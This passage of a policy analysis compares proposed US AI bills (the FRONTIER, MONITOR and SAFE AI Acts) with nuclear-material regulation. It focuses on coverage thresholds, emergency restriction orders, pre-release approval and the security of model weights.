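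The FRONTIER Act would also grade developers by size. It would require the verifier only for a company with revenue above $5 billion that has spent at least $10 billion on AI development in 36 months. A company that had spent $8 billion on an equally dangerous model would not need one. Under the nuclear scheme, 2 kg of plutonium is in Category I whoever owns it. Grading by size does have the advantage that a company knows its size in advance, whereas it may not know what a model can do until after training. Schuett and colleagues suggest using computing power as a similar first filter, then using risk assessments to decide which further duties apply. The bill could do the same and add the verifier for any model that reaches a capability threshold.

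Under the July version, the government could restrict a model if it found an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90 unless the government renewed it, and the government would have to justify the order if the developer challenged it. This suits an emergency but does little about a model that is badly protected and not about to cause a disaster. A nuclear regulator would deal with a comparable case by refusing a licence.

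The MONITOR Act would require developers to get a regulator's approval before releasing a model. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. The bill's sponsor, Senator Schiff, had earlier praised the idea of independent monitors inside AI companies (Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*). But a thief can steal a model before its release, and a company may use its most capable models internally for months, so security for the weights needs approval earlier.

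The SAFE AI Act would cover that period, because government evaluators inside the companies would test models before internal as well as external use. It would also be the closest of the three to the nuclear arrangement, since the government would set the standards and could block a release. Its value for security would depend on whether those standards describe the attacker that companies must defend against. If they only list measures, the government would take on responsibility for a list that may soon be out of date. If they only ask for "adequate" security, the companies would again decide for themselves which attacker to defend against.

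Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect only after 18 months, although the emergency powers would start almost immediately. Writing a good adversary description and training evaluators could easily take that long. A short list of baseline measures for weight security would take less time, so Congress could require it from the start.
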